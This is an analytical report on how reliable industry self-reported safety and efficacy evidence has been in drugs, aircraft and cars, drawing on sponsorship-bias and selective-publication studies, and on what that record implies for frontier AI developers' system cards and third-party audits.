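# How reliable industry's own safety reports have been in pharmaceuticals, aviation and cars, and what that implies for AI developers

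## How safety is reported in drugs, aircraft, cars and frontier AI

A self-report is a company's own statement about how safe its product is, or how well it works, based on tests that the company ran or paid for. Most of the early evidence on any new medicine, airliner or car takes this form. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, notes that carmakers run the fuel-economy tests on their new models, sunscreen manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their products, and drug companies conduct trials of their own drugs. There are decent reasons for this, since the maker has the product first and knows it best, and it seems fair that the firm that stands to profit should pay for the testing. The drawback is that this firm has a financial interest in a good result.

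Governments added regulation to companies' own safety reporting slowly, and often after deaths. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that US law required approval of drugs before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed over 100 people, and that the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961 led to further requirements on efficacy (whether a drug works). In aviation, industry leaders pushed for the first federal law, in 1926, because they thought the public would not fly without it.

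Companies that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the best, now publish their own safety reports too. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside audits of these companies, partly on the grounds that firms in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. How strongly that record supports their argument depends first on what the firms in each industry had to report, and to whom.

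### Who tests, who pays and who sees the data

Before testing a new compound on people, a drug company sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan, and FDA staff check that the trials will not put volunteers at unreasonable risk. The company then runs the trials itself or hires a contractor. Oostrom cites an estimate that industry funds 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. To sell the drug, the company files a New Drug Application (NDA). The federal rule on these filings, eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, requires reports of every study of the drug that the company sponsored, including controlled trials it stopped early, with the written plan for each. It also requires tables of data on each patient in the main trials, and individual case forms for everyone who died or who dropped out because of an adverse event, whether or not anybody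 blamed the drug.

The regulator therefore holds something close to the raw data. According to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived FDA page, reviewers may redo the company's analyses and decide which patients to include. Inspectors also visit the hospitals and clinics where the trials took place, according to FDA's *Step 4*. The review team has six to ten months to reach a decision.

Doctors and patients see much less. They can read whichever trial articles journals publish and search ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where sponsors must generally post results within a year of completing a trial. According to *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026), the posted tables cover who took part, the main and secondary outcomes, and adverse events. Phase 1 trials, the first small tests in people, are exempt. In July 2025 the FDA also published more than 200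 of its letters rejecting drugs. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* thought companies could no longer easily misstate why a drug was rejected.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. Here too, the manufacturer does the work and pays for it. Under FAA rules, it must show that the design meets every requirement, explain how it showed this, sign a statement that it has complied, and submit the design with test reports and calculations. It must also provide the pilot for the flight tests. Most of the underlying engineering data stays with the manufacturer.

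FAA engineers do not check all of these submissions themselves. According to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the federal government has used private persons to examine and inspect aircraft since at least 1927, and in the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began appointing individual engineers, inspectors and pilot examiners to act for it. Since the 1950s manufacturers have been able to do some of the certification work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* cites the statute that permits this. Under this arrangement, usually called delegated certification, the manufacturer's own employees approve parts of a design on the regulator's behalf.

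People disagree about whether this delegation is self-certification. The FAA says it has never let companies certify their own aircraft, that it strictly oversees delegated staff, and that it stays directly involved wherever a feature is new. Brundage and colleagues call it self-certification and see a dangerous conflict of interest in it. Both views are partly right, because the FAA keeps the legal authority but the person who exercises it is paid by the manufacturer. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress shifted from trying to streamline certification to tightening oversight of it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes. Passengers ordinarily see only that an aircraft is certified, though they can read the investigators' report if it crashes.

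The United States and Europe regulate cars differently. In the United States, the maker certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the government does not approve it before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes the standards, buys and tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall. Exhaust emissions are an exception. The Environmental Protection Agency must issue a certificate before a model goes on sale, but it relies largely on tests from the maker's own laboratory and repeats only some of them. In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of car before sale. The evidence comes from a testing firm that the maker pays, and the firm may simply watch the maker's staff carry out the test. An approval from one EU country holds in all the others. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars on the market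 and fine manufacturers.

In both places the detailed test data stays mainly with the maker and the authority, while the buyer gets a label with a fuel consumption figure. But the buyer also gets the car, and anyone with the right instruments can drive it and measure its exhaust emissions. This mattered a lot for what outsiders later learned about the industry.

For frontier AI, the main self-report is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer runs and pays for most of the tests, and holds the model's internal parameters, training data and logs. It may also invite third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test the model or check the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues surveyed these arrangements as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only send the model inputs and read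 the outputs, as an ordinary customer can. A few got access before release, though rarely more than a few weeks before. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts whose terms the developer could largely shape, and they needed the developer's goodwill to be invited back. Some system cards mentioned outside testers without naming them.

No regulator approves AI models before release the way the FDA approves drugs. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to undergo outside evaluation if they can find a qualified evaluator, but signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The public can query a released model, much as a motorist can measure a car, but it cannot query a model that the developer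 uses only internally. A model on sale may also change after the developer publishes its report, sometimes without any new outside test.

### Priors, reference classes and likelihood ratios

Under the standard approach, how much a favourable self-report should change a reader's mind depends on the prior and the likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability the reader gives a claim before considering the report. One way to set it is to use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a starting estimate. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

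Suppose that 100 new products come to market, of which 80 are safe and 20 are not. Every maker of a safe product reports that it is safe. Of the 20 makers with an unsafe product, 10 say so and the other 10 report that it is safe. Of the 90 favourable reports, 80 are true, so a favourable report raises the probability that a product is safe from 80% to about 89%. Such a report is twice as likely for a safe product as for an unsafe one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds of safety from 4:1 to 8:1.

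The value of a favourable report depends on how many of those 20 makers reported that their products were safe. If all of them had, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and a favourable report would give the reader no information. If only one had, the ratio would be 20, and 80 of the 81 favourable reports would be true.

The likelihood ratio is easily confused with the share of favourable reports that turn out to be wrong, which also depends on how many products are safe. In the first version of the example, 10 of the 90 favourable reports are wrong, or one in nine. If the makers behave exactly as before in a market where only 20 products are safe and 80 are not, 40 of the 60 favourable reports are wrong, or two in three. A figure for how often drug companies' claims failed therefore cannot simply be applied to AI developers, because it reflects both the companies' candour and how often their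 drugs were any good.

Choosing a reference class also requires judgement. A wide class, such as "claims by firms about their own products", offers many cases that resemble the new one only loosely. A narrow class fits better but may hold too few cases with a known outcome to yield a number.

### Four ways a self-report can mislead

The simplest way a company's safety reporting can mislead is by leaving out results. Suppose a company runs five trials of a drug, two come out well, and it publishes only those two. Every sentence in both articles may be true. This is usually called selective reporting, and readers can detect it only with a list of the trials made before the results were known. Pre-registration provides that list by recording each trial and its main outcome in a public registry beforehand. AI has no general equivalent. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely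 tell from public information whether a developer softened or left out its negative findings.

A company can also design a test to favour its product, even if it reports every result. In a drug trial, it might choose a weak rival drug for the comparison, or a dose or group of patients that suits its own product. Oostrom distinguishes this bias, which enters when the trial is planned and conducted, from selective reporting, which enters afterwards in what the company presents and publishes. AI tests can be biased in the same way simply because testers don't try hard enough. When they test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a low score is reassuring, and testers who make little effort will get one. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do.

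In falsification, the company or someone working for it invents or alters data, or rigs the product for the test. One example is a defeat device, which is software or hardware that makes a car's emission controls work properly in the official test and less well on the road, as in the Volkswagen case. The laboratory's instruments can be accurate even when a car has one. FDA inspectors look for data that has been fabricated, manipulated or withheld. They have less need to look for trial designs that favor the drug, because the company has already had to file the plan for each controlled trial.

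In the last case, the maker tests its product honestly, reports everything and believes the results, but the product is still unsafe. Brundage and colleagues put this kind of error first among the reasons why a developer's own evaluations fall short, ahead of bad incentives. Developers have a limited ability to foresee the risks of systems that nobody has built before, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. The tests may also be flawed, for instance when the questions have leaked into the model's training data. Fines and whistleblowers do little here, since nobody inside the company knows of a problem to report. An outside check helps if the evaluators bring different methods or have enough time. At present, outside AI evaluators usually have a few weeks at most and a fraction of the developer's computing power, so they may well share the developer's blind spots.

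Incentives can also bias a report through honest mistakes. A team will tend to look for a bug in the test when a result is alarming, and is more likely to move on when the result is the one it hoped for.

### Why scandals cannot give a rate

Most people's sense of corporate self-reporting comes from its disasters. Brundage and colleagues draw on several, including the 737 MAX, the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and the contaminated baby formula that put thousands of Chinese infants in hospital in 2008. These cases are useful for showing how a system of checks fails, who noticed, and what pressure staff were under, but they cannot show how often such systems fail, because failures attract public attention and successful certifications rarely do.

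A history of an industry's scandals can't show how often its safety reports are false, because it leaves out both the honest reports and the deceptions that nobody found. If an industry issues 1,000 safety reports, and journalists and courts uncover 10 that are seriously false, the history will contain ten cases whether the total number of seriously false reports is 30 (3%) or 300 (30%). The scandals that surface are also unrepresentative, leaning towards fraud and products that killed people, since those bring investigators with the power to seize documents, while a trial that makes a drug look good by comparing it with a weak one seldom makes the news.

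To measure how often reporting fails, researchers have to choose which reports to examine without regard to how they turned out. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent formal letters in October to Duchesnay and Addex for failing to report trial results. Those two cases don't show how common the failure is. Earlier in 2026, FDA staff examined all the studies that were highly likely to be required to post results and were past the deadline, and found that 29.6% had nothing posted (FDA, 2026). They selected studies by type and date, whatever the results, so the 29.6% measures how often results went unposted in that group.

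The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies far too often suppress unfavourable results. Some surely do, but the percentage of missing results alone cannot establish it, because a missing result may be a favourable one that nobody got round to posting, and some of the trials behind the FDA's reminders had public funding. To show suppression, someone has to obtain the missing results and compare them with the published ones.

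A sample chosen in this way also represents only the population it came from. Oostrom's data come from two large reviews that tried to gather every double-blind trial, published or not, of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. She chose those drugs for the size of their market and because the data existed, not for how their makers had behaved. Even so, a rate found for psychiatric drugs can't be assumed to hold for cancer drugs, and still less for software.

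## Drug trials paid for by the maker compared with trials paid for by others

Researchers can examine drug companies' reports without choosing them by outcome if they gather the trials in some area of medicine, sort them by who paid, and count how often each group favoured the product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pools 75 papers that did this for drugs and medical devices. It is a review by Cochrane, an international network of researchers that searches for all the studies on a medical question and combines them. The 75 papers compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, and are among the hundreds of studies of industry influence published since the mid-1990s.

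### How much more often sponsored trials favour the product

Trials sponsored by the maker had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other trials, according to a Cochrane review's estimate from 25 papers. With this risk ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent trials favoured the drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data after allowing for chance) is 1.17 to 1.37, so even the low end leaves a clear gap. The estimate has been fairly stable. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* notes that the review's 2012 edition put the ratio at 1.32.

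The gap is at least as wide for the conclusions researchers write about their results. Sponsored trials reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers), although Cochrane rates this evidence as low quality and the efficacy evidence as moderate. Six papers also checked whether a study's conclusions agreed with its results. Agreement was less common in sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98), so doctors have somewhat more reason to be wary of a sponsored article's conclusions than of its results tables.

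An efficacy ratio of 1.27 means that about 21% of the favourable results in sponsored trials are beyond the number expected at the independent rate. If a proportion p of independent trials favour the drug, then 1.27p of the sponsored ones do, so the excess is 0.27p, or 0.27/1.27 of the favourable sponsored results. In the example above, that is roughly 14 of the 64. The ends of the confidence interval give 15% and 27%.

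Attributing this 21% to sponsorship assumes that the sponsored trials would have favoured the product as often as the independent ones if somebody else had paid for them. This requires companies and universities, on average, to test equally good drugs against equally strong alternatives. The 21% also does not mean that one in five favourable results is false. Independent trials can be wrong too, and a sponsored trial that got a good result because the rival drug was weak may still be accurate about that comparison.

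### Why the usual quality checks miss it

The standard questions for assessing a trial's risk of bias are whether the researchers assigned treatments at random, whether anyone could foresee the next patient's treatment, whether the trial was blinded, so that patients and doctors didn't know who was getting which treatment, how many patients the trial lost, and whether the article left out outcomes that the researchers had measured. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other trials on most of these points, but sponsored trials had adequate blinding 1.25 times as often (1.05 to 1.50, from 13 papers).

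The sponsored trials' clean results on the standard bias checklist are evidence in the companies' favour, and could mean that these trials are simply better run and deserve their good results. Cochrane's reviewers concluded instead that there is an industry bias the checklist does not detect. The checklist has no question about whether the rival drug was a strong one, and it covers outcomes missing from an article but not whole trials missing from the literature. Still, a clean checklist is equally compatible with there being no bias. To choose between the two explanations, researchers need trials that differ in who paid but are otherwise as similar as possible.

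### The objection that companies fund better drugs

A late-stage trial can cost a company tens of millions of dollars, so it will try to drop weak drugs before that stage. A university or a government agency may have other reasons for running a trial. If companies are good at picking drugs that work, their trials will have favorable results more often even when everyone involved is honest, and Cochrane's risk ratio will overstate the bias. Companies may also choose weaker rivals to test their drugs against. That is misleading, but a reader who checks the trial's design can allow for it without distrusting the numbers.

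At least for psychiatric drugs, sponsored drugs do better partly because companies choose favourable comparisons and partly because the same drug does better against the same rival when its maker pays for the trial. In the raw comparison in Oostrom's *Online Appendix*, sponsored drugs beat the rest by 0.38 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results vary across the trials. Companies had picked more effective drugs to test. They had also picked rivals that were 0.13 standard deviations less effective, judging by how those rivals did in other trials. When Oostrom compared only trials of the same pair of drugs, the gap fell to 0.17. Some of that fall is an artefact, because placebos count as unsponsored and naturally do badly. Even so, treating the raw gap as a measure of bias would overstate the bias by a factor of two.

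### The same two drugs under different funders

Oostrom's method relies on different parties often testing the same two drugs against each other. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next 15 years funded trials of it against Prozac, which Eli Lilly made. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All were double-blind trials of the same two molecules, so Effexor's merits can't explain the difference.

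Oostrom applied the same logic to 509 published trials. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, supplied the data, employed one of the researchers or appeared in their conflict-of-interest statement. For antidepressants, the main outcome was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks. In trials comparing paroxetine with a placebo under the maker's sponsorship, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded and 31% of those on placebo did, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the only trial without the maker's sponsorship, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of two points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two leads, 14 points. Because the second lead comes from a single trial, this example illustrates the method but is not reliable evidence about paroxetine itself. The effect favoured the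 sponsor in 31 of the 42 drug combinations where Oostrom could make this comparison.

Across all the drugs, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's lead over the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial. The average lead was 0.35, so the effect is about half as large as the typical advantage that these trials report. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, on a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to come top in their trial, on a base of 39%. The half is a rough figure, and it moves a good deal when Oostrom changes which trials she compares:

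| Trials compared | Sponsorship effect (standard deviations) | Average lead | Effect as share of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 | 0.35 | 49% |
| Antidepressants only | 0.22 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Antipsychotics only | 0.09 | 0.31 | 30% |
| Company-funded against independent | 0.16 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Company-funded only | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |
| After the drugs' approval | 0.15 | 0.43 | 34% |
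| Leaving out trials before 1991 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 31% |
| Larger trials given more weight | 0.10 | 0.30 | 33% |

The antipsychotic estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Most of the evidence therefore comes from antidepressants, and newer and larger trials show a smaller effect. A third may be a better summary than a half for the trials that companies run now.

The row for company-funded trials alone is the most useful for answering the confounding objection. Drug companies paid for all of these trials and only the company changed, so the effect can't be explained by academics running sloppier trials or by some unrecorded difference between academic and company trials. Oostrom found a larger effect here, 0.25, which she explains by each company pushing in its own direction, whereas an independent funder has no stake in either drug. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.04 to 0.46, so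 the effect may not be larger than in the comparison with independent trials, but there does seem to be one.

Timing and luck could also explain the effect without any bias. Sponsored trials of a given pair of drugs tend to come about four years earlier than trials paid for by others. A drug whose early trials overstate its benefit by chance is more likely to win approval, and later trials will tend to show a smaller benefit, whoever pays for them. Adjusting for how long before or after approval each trial appeared reduced the effect to 0.14, which suggests that luck accounts for a minor part of it.

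The companies might also have designed their trials to favour their own drugs. For example, a 1996 review with no company sponsor found St John's wort better than placebo for mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb had no benefit in major depression. Critics complained that the trial's patients were more seriously ill than even the herb's advocates claimed it could help. But when Oostrom allowed for trial length, dose, enrolment, dropout, and patients' age, sex and severity of illness, the effect of sponsorship fell only from 0.17 to 0.16. She had no data on how closely staff monitored patients or how reliably patients took their pills, so differences in design that she could not measure could still matter.

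The sponsorship effect also seems to grow with the size of the incentive. It was larger for drugs that were early in their class and for those prescribed more in the five years after approval. The second pattern is hard to interpret, since a drug that looks better in its trials will presumably sell better too.

### Trials that never appeared

Sponsored and independent trials differ most clearly in which ones get published. Oostrom found 77 unpublished trials of the same drugs. When a drug's maker sponsored the trial, a result one standard deviation better was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. Without the maker's sponsorship, the increase was about three points, which could easily be chance. The sponsorship effect was also reversed in the unpublished trials, where a drug looked worse when its maker sponsored the trial than when it didn't. This is what one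 would expect if companies published their good results and withheld the poor ones.

How much of the 0.17 this explains depends on how many trials are still missing. Adding the 77 unpublished trials to the sample cut the effect by 20%, but there are surely more unpublished trials. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials that appeared in the public registry between 2006 and 2010, Oostrom's sample had results for only 23%, which implies about four trials for each one in the sample. The effect falls by about half if each unpublished trial she found represents four trials, and by about 90% if every trial in the sample does.

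The 90% figure is uncertain because Oostrom reached it by copying each of her unpublished trials 19 times, assuming that the missing trials resemble the few unpublished ones she had. The missing trials might be less favourable to the sponsor, or many might have been abandoned for reasons unrelated to their results, such as slow recruitment. A safer conclusion is that missing trials explain a substantial part of the effect and perhaps most of it. A better method is to obtain the missing trials from the regulator, as Erick Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants in 2008.

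If missing trials are the main problem, pre-registration should help. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials that were not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in trials published before the rule took hold and about 0.07 in those published after 2005, a statistically significant drop. Oostrom also compared pre-registered trials with the rest, regardless of publication date. The effect was 0.19 for trials that were not pre-registered and approximately zero for those that were. This comparison is weaker, because only 12% of her sample was pre-registered and the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

 

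Registration may not explain all of the decline. The legal duty to post results dates from 2007, and journals and companies were already under pressure to be more open. Oostrom says she can't fully separate these influences. When she added the unpublished trials to the analysis, pre-registration was still associated with a smaller sponsorship effect, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, even at the 10% level. Registration also does little for readers if the results are never made public, and she could find no results for most of the 163 registered trials.

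### What the registry's p-values show

The registry now holds enough results for researchers to look for tampering directly. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, collected 12,621 p-values from the main outcomes of 4,977 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug were no different from the comparison. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. If companies were nudging borderline results past that threshold, unusually many p-values should fall just below 5%. Earlier researchers had found this pattern in journal articles in the life sciences, economics and business studies.

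Adda and colleagues found no spike in p-values around 0.05 in the registry after excluding Colgate-Palmolive, which had entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. They took this to be a reporting mistake, and those entries alone would have produced a spike.

They also found a pattern that looks much worse for companies at first. The share of company trial results that were statistically significant rose from 45.7% in phase 2 to 70.6% in phase 3, the later and larger trials on which approval mainly depends. For other sponsors, the share was almost the same in both phases, at 34.8% in phase 3. A critic could take the companies' rise as a sign that they hide failures when more depends on the result.

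Much of the rise in the share of significant results from phase 2 to phase 3 comes from companies dropping drugs that did poorly in phase 2. Adda and colleagues matched phase 2 trials to later phase 3 trials of the same drug for the same condition, and estimated how the chance of continuing rose with the strength of the early result. They then calculated how many phase 3 results would be significant if this selection were the only cause of the rise. For the ten largest companies, selection explained all but 3.4 points of a 21.9-point rise, and the remainder could be chance. For smaller companies, it left 18.4 points of a 25.8-point rise unexplained. Smaller companies' phase 3 results also became abruptly more frequent at the 5% significance threshold, which suggests that some of these companies did not report results that fell short. Adda and colleagues think that small firms may have less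 reputation to lose.

Their calculation assumes that a drug will do as well in phase 3 as in a similar phase 2 trial. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Phase 3 trials enrol more patients, which makes a real effect easier to detect, but strong early results are often partly luck, so drugs that advance because of them will tend to do worse the next time. The 18.4 points are therefore a rough estimate. Neither problem obviously affects small companies more than large ones, so the contrast between the two groups is more reliable.

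The large companies' clean result fits with the smaller sponsorship effect that Oostrom found after 2005, since most of the registry's results come from trials after 2007. But this kind of test can't detect every bias. A company that compares its drug with a weak rival will get a significant result without manipulating data, and its p-value will look normal.

### Fields where the gap is small, and newer comparisons

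The gap does not appear everywhere. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies. Five found a link between company funding and favourable results, and six did not, but only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically. In heart disease, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports nearly the same treatment effects in company-funded and other trials (a ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference). But companies had funded 88% of those trials, and the researchers warn that the remaining 12% may have been too few to reveal a difference.

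This shortage of independent trials is a growing problem for the method. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes a study of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Companies funded 68% of them, and company analysts took part in 47%. The sponsored trials typically favoured the sponsor, though the researchers say this doesn't necessarily prove bias. The comparison also has the same weakness as any other that doesn't compare trials of the same drugs.

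The most recent comparisons are too narrow to replace Cochrane's pooled estimate. Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, examined drugs for pain after wisdom-tooth extraction, and *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) examined online treatment for insomnia. The current international guideline on planning trials, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, still relies on the Cochrane estimate when it warns that company funding is associated with favourable conclusions. The companion guideline on reporting trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, recommends that researchers state who funded a trial and what part the funder played in its design, analysis and write-up.

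### Efficacy and harms

Almost all of this evidence concerns efficacy rather than safety. Cochrane found only four papers that compared how often sponsored and other trials reported favourable results on harms. The pooled risk ratio was 1.37, which looks worse than the figure for efficacy, but its confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored trials might report favourable results on harms about a third less often than other trials, or nearly three times as often. Cochrane's summary calls the harms results "similar", which is too generous, because four papers with an interval this wide can't show either similarity or bias. Cochrane rates the evidence as very low quality.

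An AI developer's claim that its model is safe is closer to a drug company's claim about harms than to one about efficacy. Drug companies have a similar incentive to shade both kinds of claim, since side effects can hurt a drug's sales just as weak benefits can. But the bias may not be the same size, and the figures of 21% and 0.17 standard deviations cover only efficacy.

Harms are also harder to measure, and a company can miss a rare one even if it runs a trial perfectly and publishes every result. In Oostrom's sample, the average group had 100 patients and the average trial lasted nine weeks. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that a group of 100 will include no such injury.

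## What drug companies published compared with what regulators held

Sorting trials by who paid for them shows which way company reports are biased, but not what a particular company left out. To find omissions, researchers need a complete list of the company's trials kept by someone outside the company. The FDA has one for drugs sold in the United States.

### Why the FDA's files work as a yardstick

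A company seeking approval must file all its trials with the FDA, and the agency receives the plan for each one before it starts. The company therefore can't hide a trial that went badly from the agency, or promote a minor outcome to the main one after seeing the results. For this reason, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) treats the FDA's reviews as a gold standard. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the review process also leaves companies less room to distort the analysis.

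To compare published results with the FDA's records, researchers list every trial in the agency's reviews of a drug, note the agency's verdict on each, and look for the matching journal article. The FDA counts a trial as positive if the drug clearly beat the placebo on the main outcome, which the company had to name in advance.

The comparison misses some problems. A company that invented data would presumably send the same figures to the FDA and to the journal, so the two would match. The FDA files leave out trials that companies run after approval, and there is no public review of a drug that a company abandons before applying. Outsiders also see only what the FDA releases. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used files on six antidepressants requested under the Freedom of Information Act, but the documents released lacked the average improvement for nine trials in which the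 drug had failed to beat placebo. The paper took the figures for four of the nine from a public register run by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), so in those cases the company had been more open than the regulator.

### Seventy-four trials of older antidepressants

Erick Turner's first study, published in 2008, covered 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. According to the summary in *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. The FDA judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that conveyed a positive outcome, and only three were published as negative or questionable.

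The published articles presented 48 of 51 trials as successes (94%), while the FDA's reviewers had judged 38 of 74 trials positive (51%). The FDA had not judged 11 of those 48 trials positive (23%). The drugs' average lead over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was inflated by about a third. The inflation ranged from 0.03 standard deviations for a slow-release form of paroxetine to 0.22 for mirtazapine.

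The success rates make the distortion look much worse than the averages do, even though both describe the same trials. A trial that narrowly misses statistical significance counts as a failure in the success rate, but it adds almost as much to the average as a narrow success does. The success rates are therefore more useful for judging whether a reported pass was really a pass, and the averages for judging how large a real benefit is.

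*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* combined Turner's 74 trials with 31 trials of newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 52 of the 105 trials negative or questionable. Ten of those 52 looked successful in print because the article left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Five more articles reported the failure but still concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. Of the 77 trials published in journals, only about ten would have looked like failures to a doctor who read just the abstracts.

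The 22 trials may have gone unpublished because the companies never wrote them up, or because journals, whose editors tend to prefer striking results, turned them down. The 11 recast trials are harder to excuse, because the companies had filed plans with the FDA that named the main outcomes.

The companies had by then given the FDA the unfavorable results, and the FDA had approved all 12 drugs anyway. So the companies reported their trials fairly fully to the FDA, which could check the results and refuse approval, and much less fully to journal readers, who could do neither. An AI developer's system card is more like the journal article than the FDA file, because no outsider has a complete list of the developer's tests.

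### What changed with newer antidepressants

In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Median patients per trial | 148 | 440 |
| Positive trials published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials published faithfully | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
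| Other trials never published | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |
| Other trials published as successes | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Lead over placebo in the FDA's files (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Lead over placebo in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Companies did better with the newer drugs, though more than half of the unfavourable trials were still either unpublished or misreported. Turner and colleagues now count 4 of the 37 unfavourable trials of older drugs as faithfully reported, which makes little difference to the comparison. Published reports overstated the newer drugs' effect size against placebo by 0.05, or about a fifth of the true effect, compared with 0.10, or about a third, for the older drugs.

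The two newer trials published as successes both tested desvenlafaxine, and both had failed. The company reported them together in one article, which handled patients who dropped out differently from the main analysis. That change produced a statistically significant benefit, which the abstract led with. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the main analysis, the drug's advantage was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.28, so chance could explain it. The article did report the separate, nonsignificant results, but they started on the fifth page of the results section, so a busy reader would come away with the wrong idea even if every number was correct.

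All eight of the poorly reported trials concerned two of the four drugs. Journals published two trials of vilazodone, both positive, while the FDA had seven, five of which had failed. In the companies' defence, three of those five tested only doses of 20 mg or less, and the two successful trials used 40 mg. For levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, journals published every trial, and the results agreed with the FDA's file.

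The 7 in 15 figure therefore reflects the practices of a few firms. Decisions within one company are not independent, but even if the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 73%.

Registered trials seem to have been more likely to be published. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 reached a journal. Six of the other eight did not. Among trials with unfavorable results, six of the eight registered ones were reported faithfully, compared with one of the seven unregistered ones. This fits Oostrom's finding that the sponsorship effect is close to zero in pre-registered trials. But five of the seven unregistered trials with unfavorable results were of vilazodone, so the difference may have more to do with that drug's developers than with registration.

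When Turner and colleagues included only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation in the newer data disappeared, and the lead over placebo was 0.33 in both the files and the journals. That comparison may be more relevant to a patient who takes the approved dose. However, the FDA approves the doses that did well, so the restriction removes much of the evidence that a company would have had reason to leave out. The 0.05 inflation is therefore a better measure of how candid companies are.

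Antidepressants may be close to the worst case. Similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs also found reporting bias, but less of it. Other researchers have found that reporting of trials for heart disease and diabetes drugs has improved since 2007. Turner and colleagues think the registration rules probably played a major part, but they point out that antidepressant makers were also facing lawsuits and bad publicity, and might have improved their reporting anyway.

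### Side effects in the articles and in the files

Turner's counts cover only whether the drugs worked. For side effects, the broadest evidence comes from *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies of Health Care* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016), which covers 28 studies that compared journal articles with unpublished sources, such as companies' full trial reports, regulators' files and registry entries. An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it.

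When researchers compared published and unpublished versions of the same trials, a median of 46% of the published versions had information on adverse events, against 95% of the unpublished ones. In the eleven studies that counted the events themselves, someone relying on the published articles alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%. For serious events, the share missed ranged from 2% to 100%.

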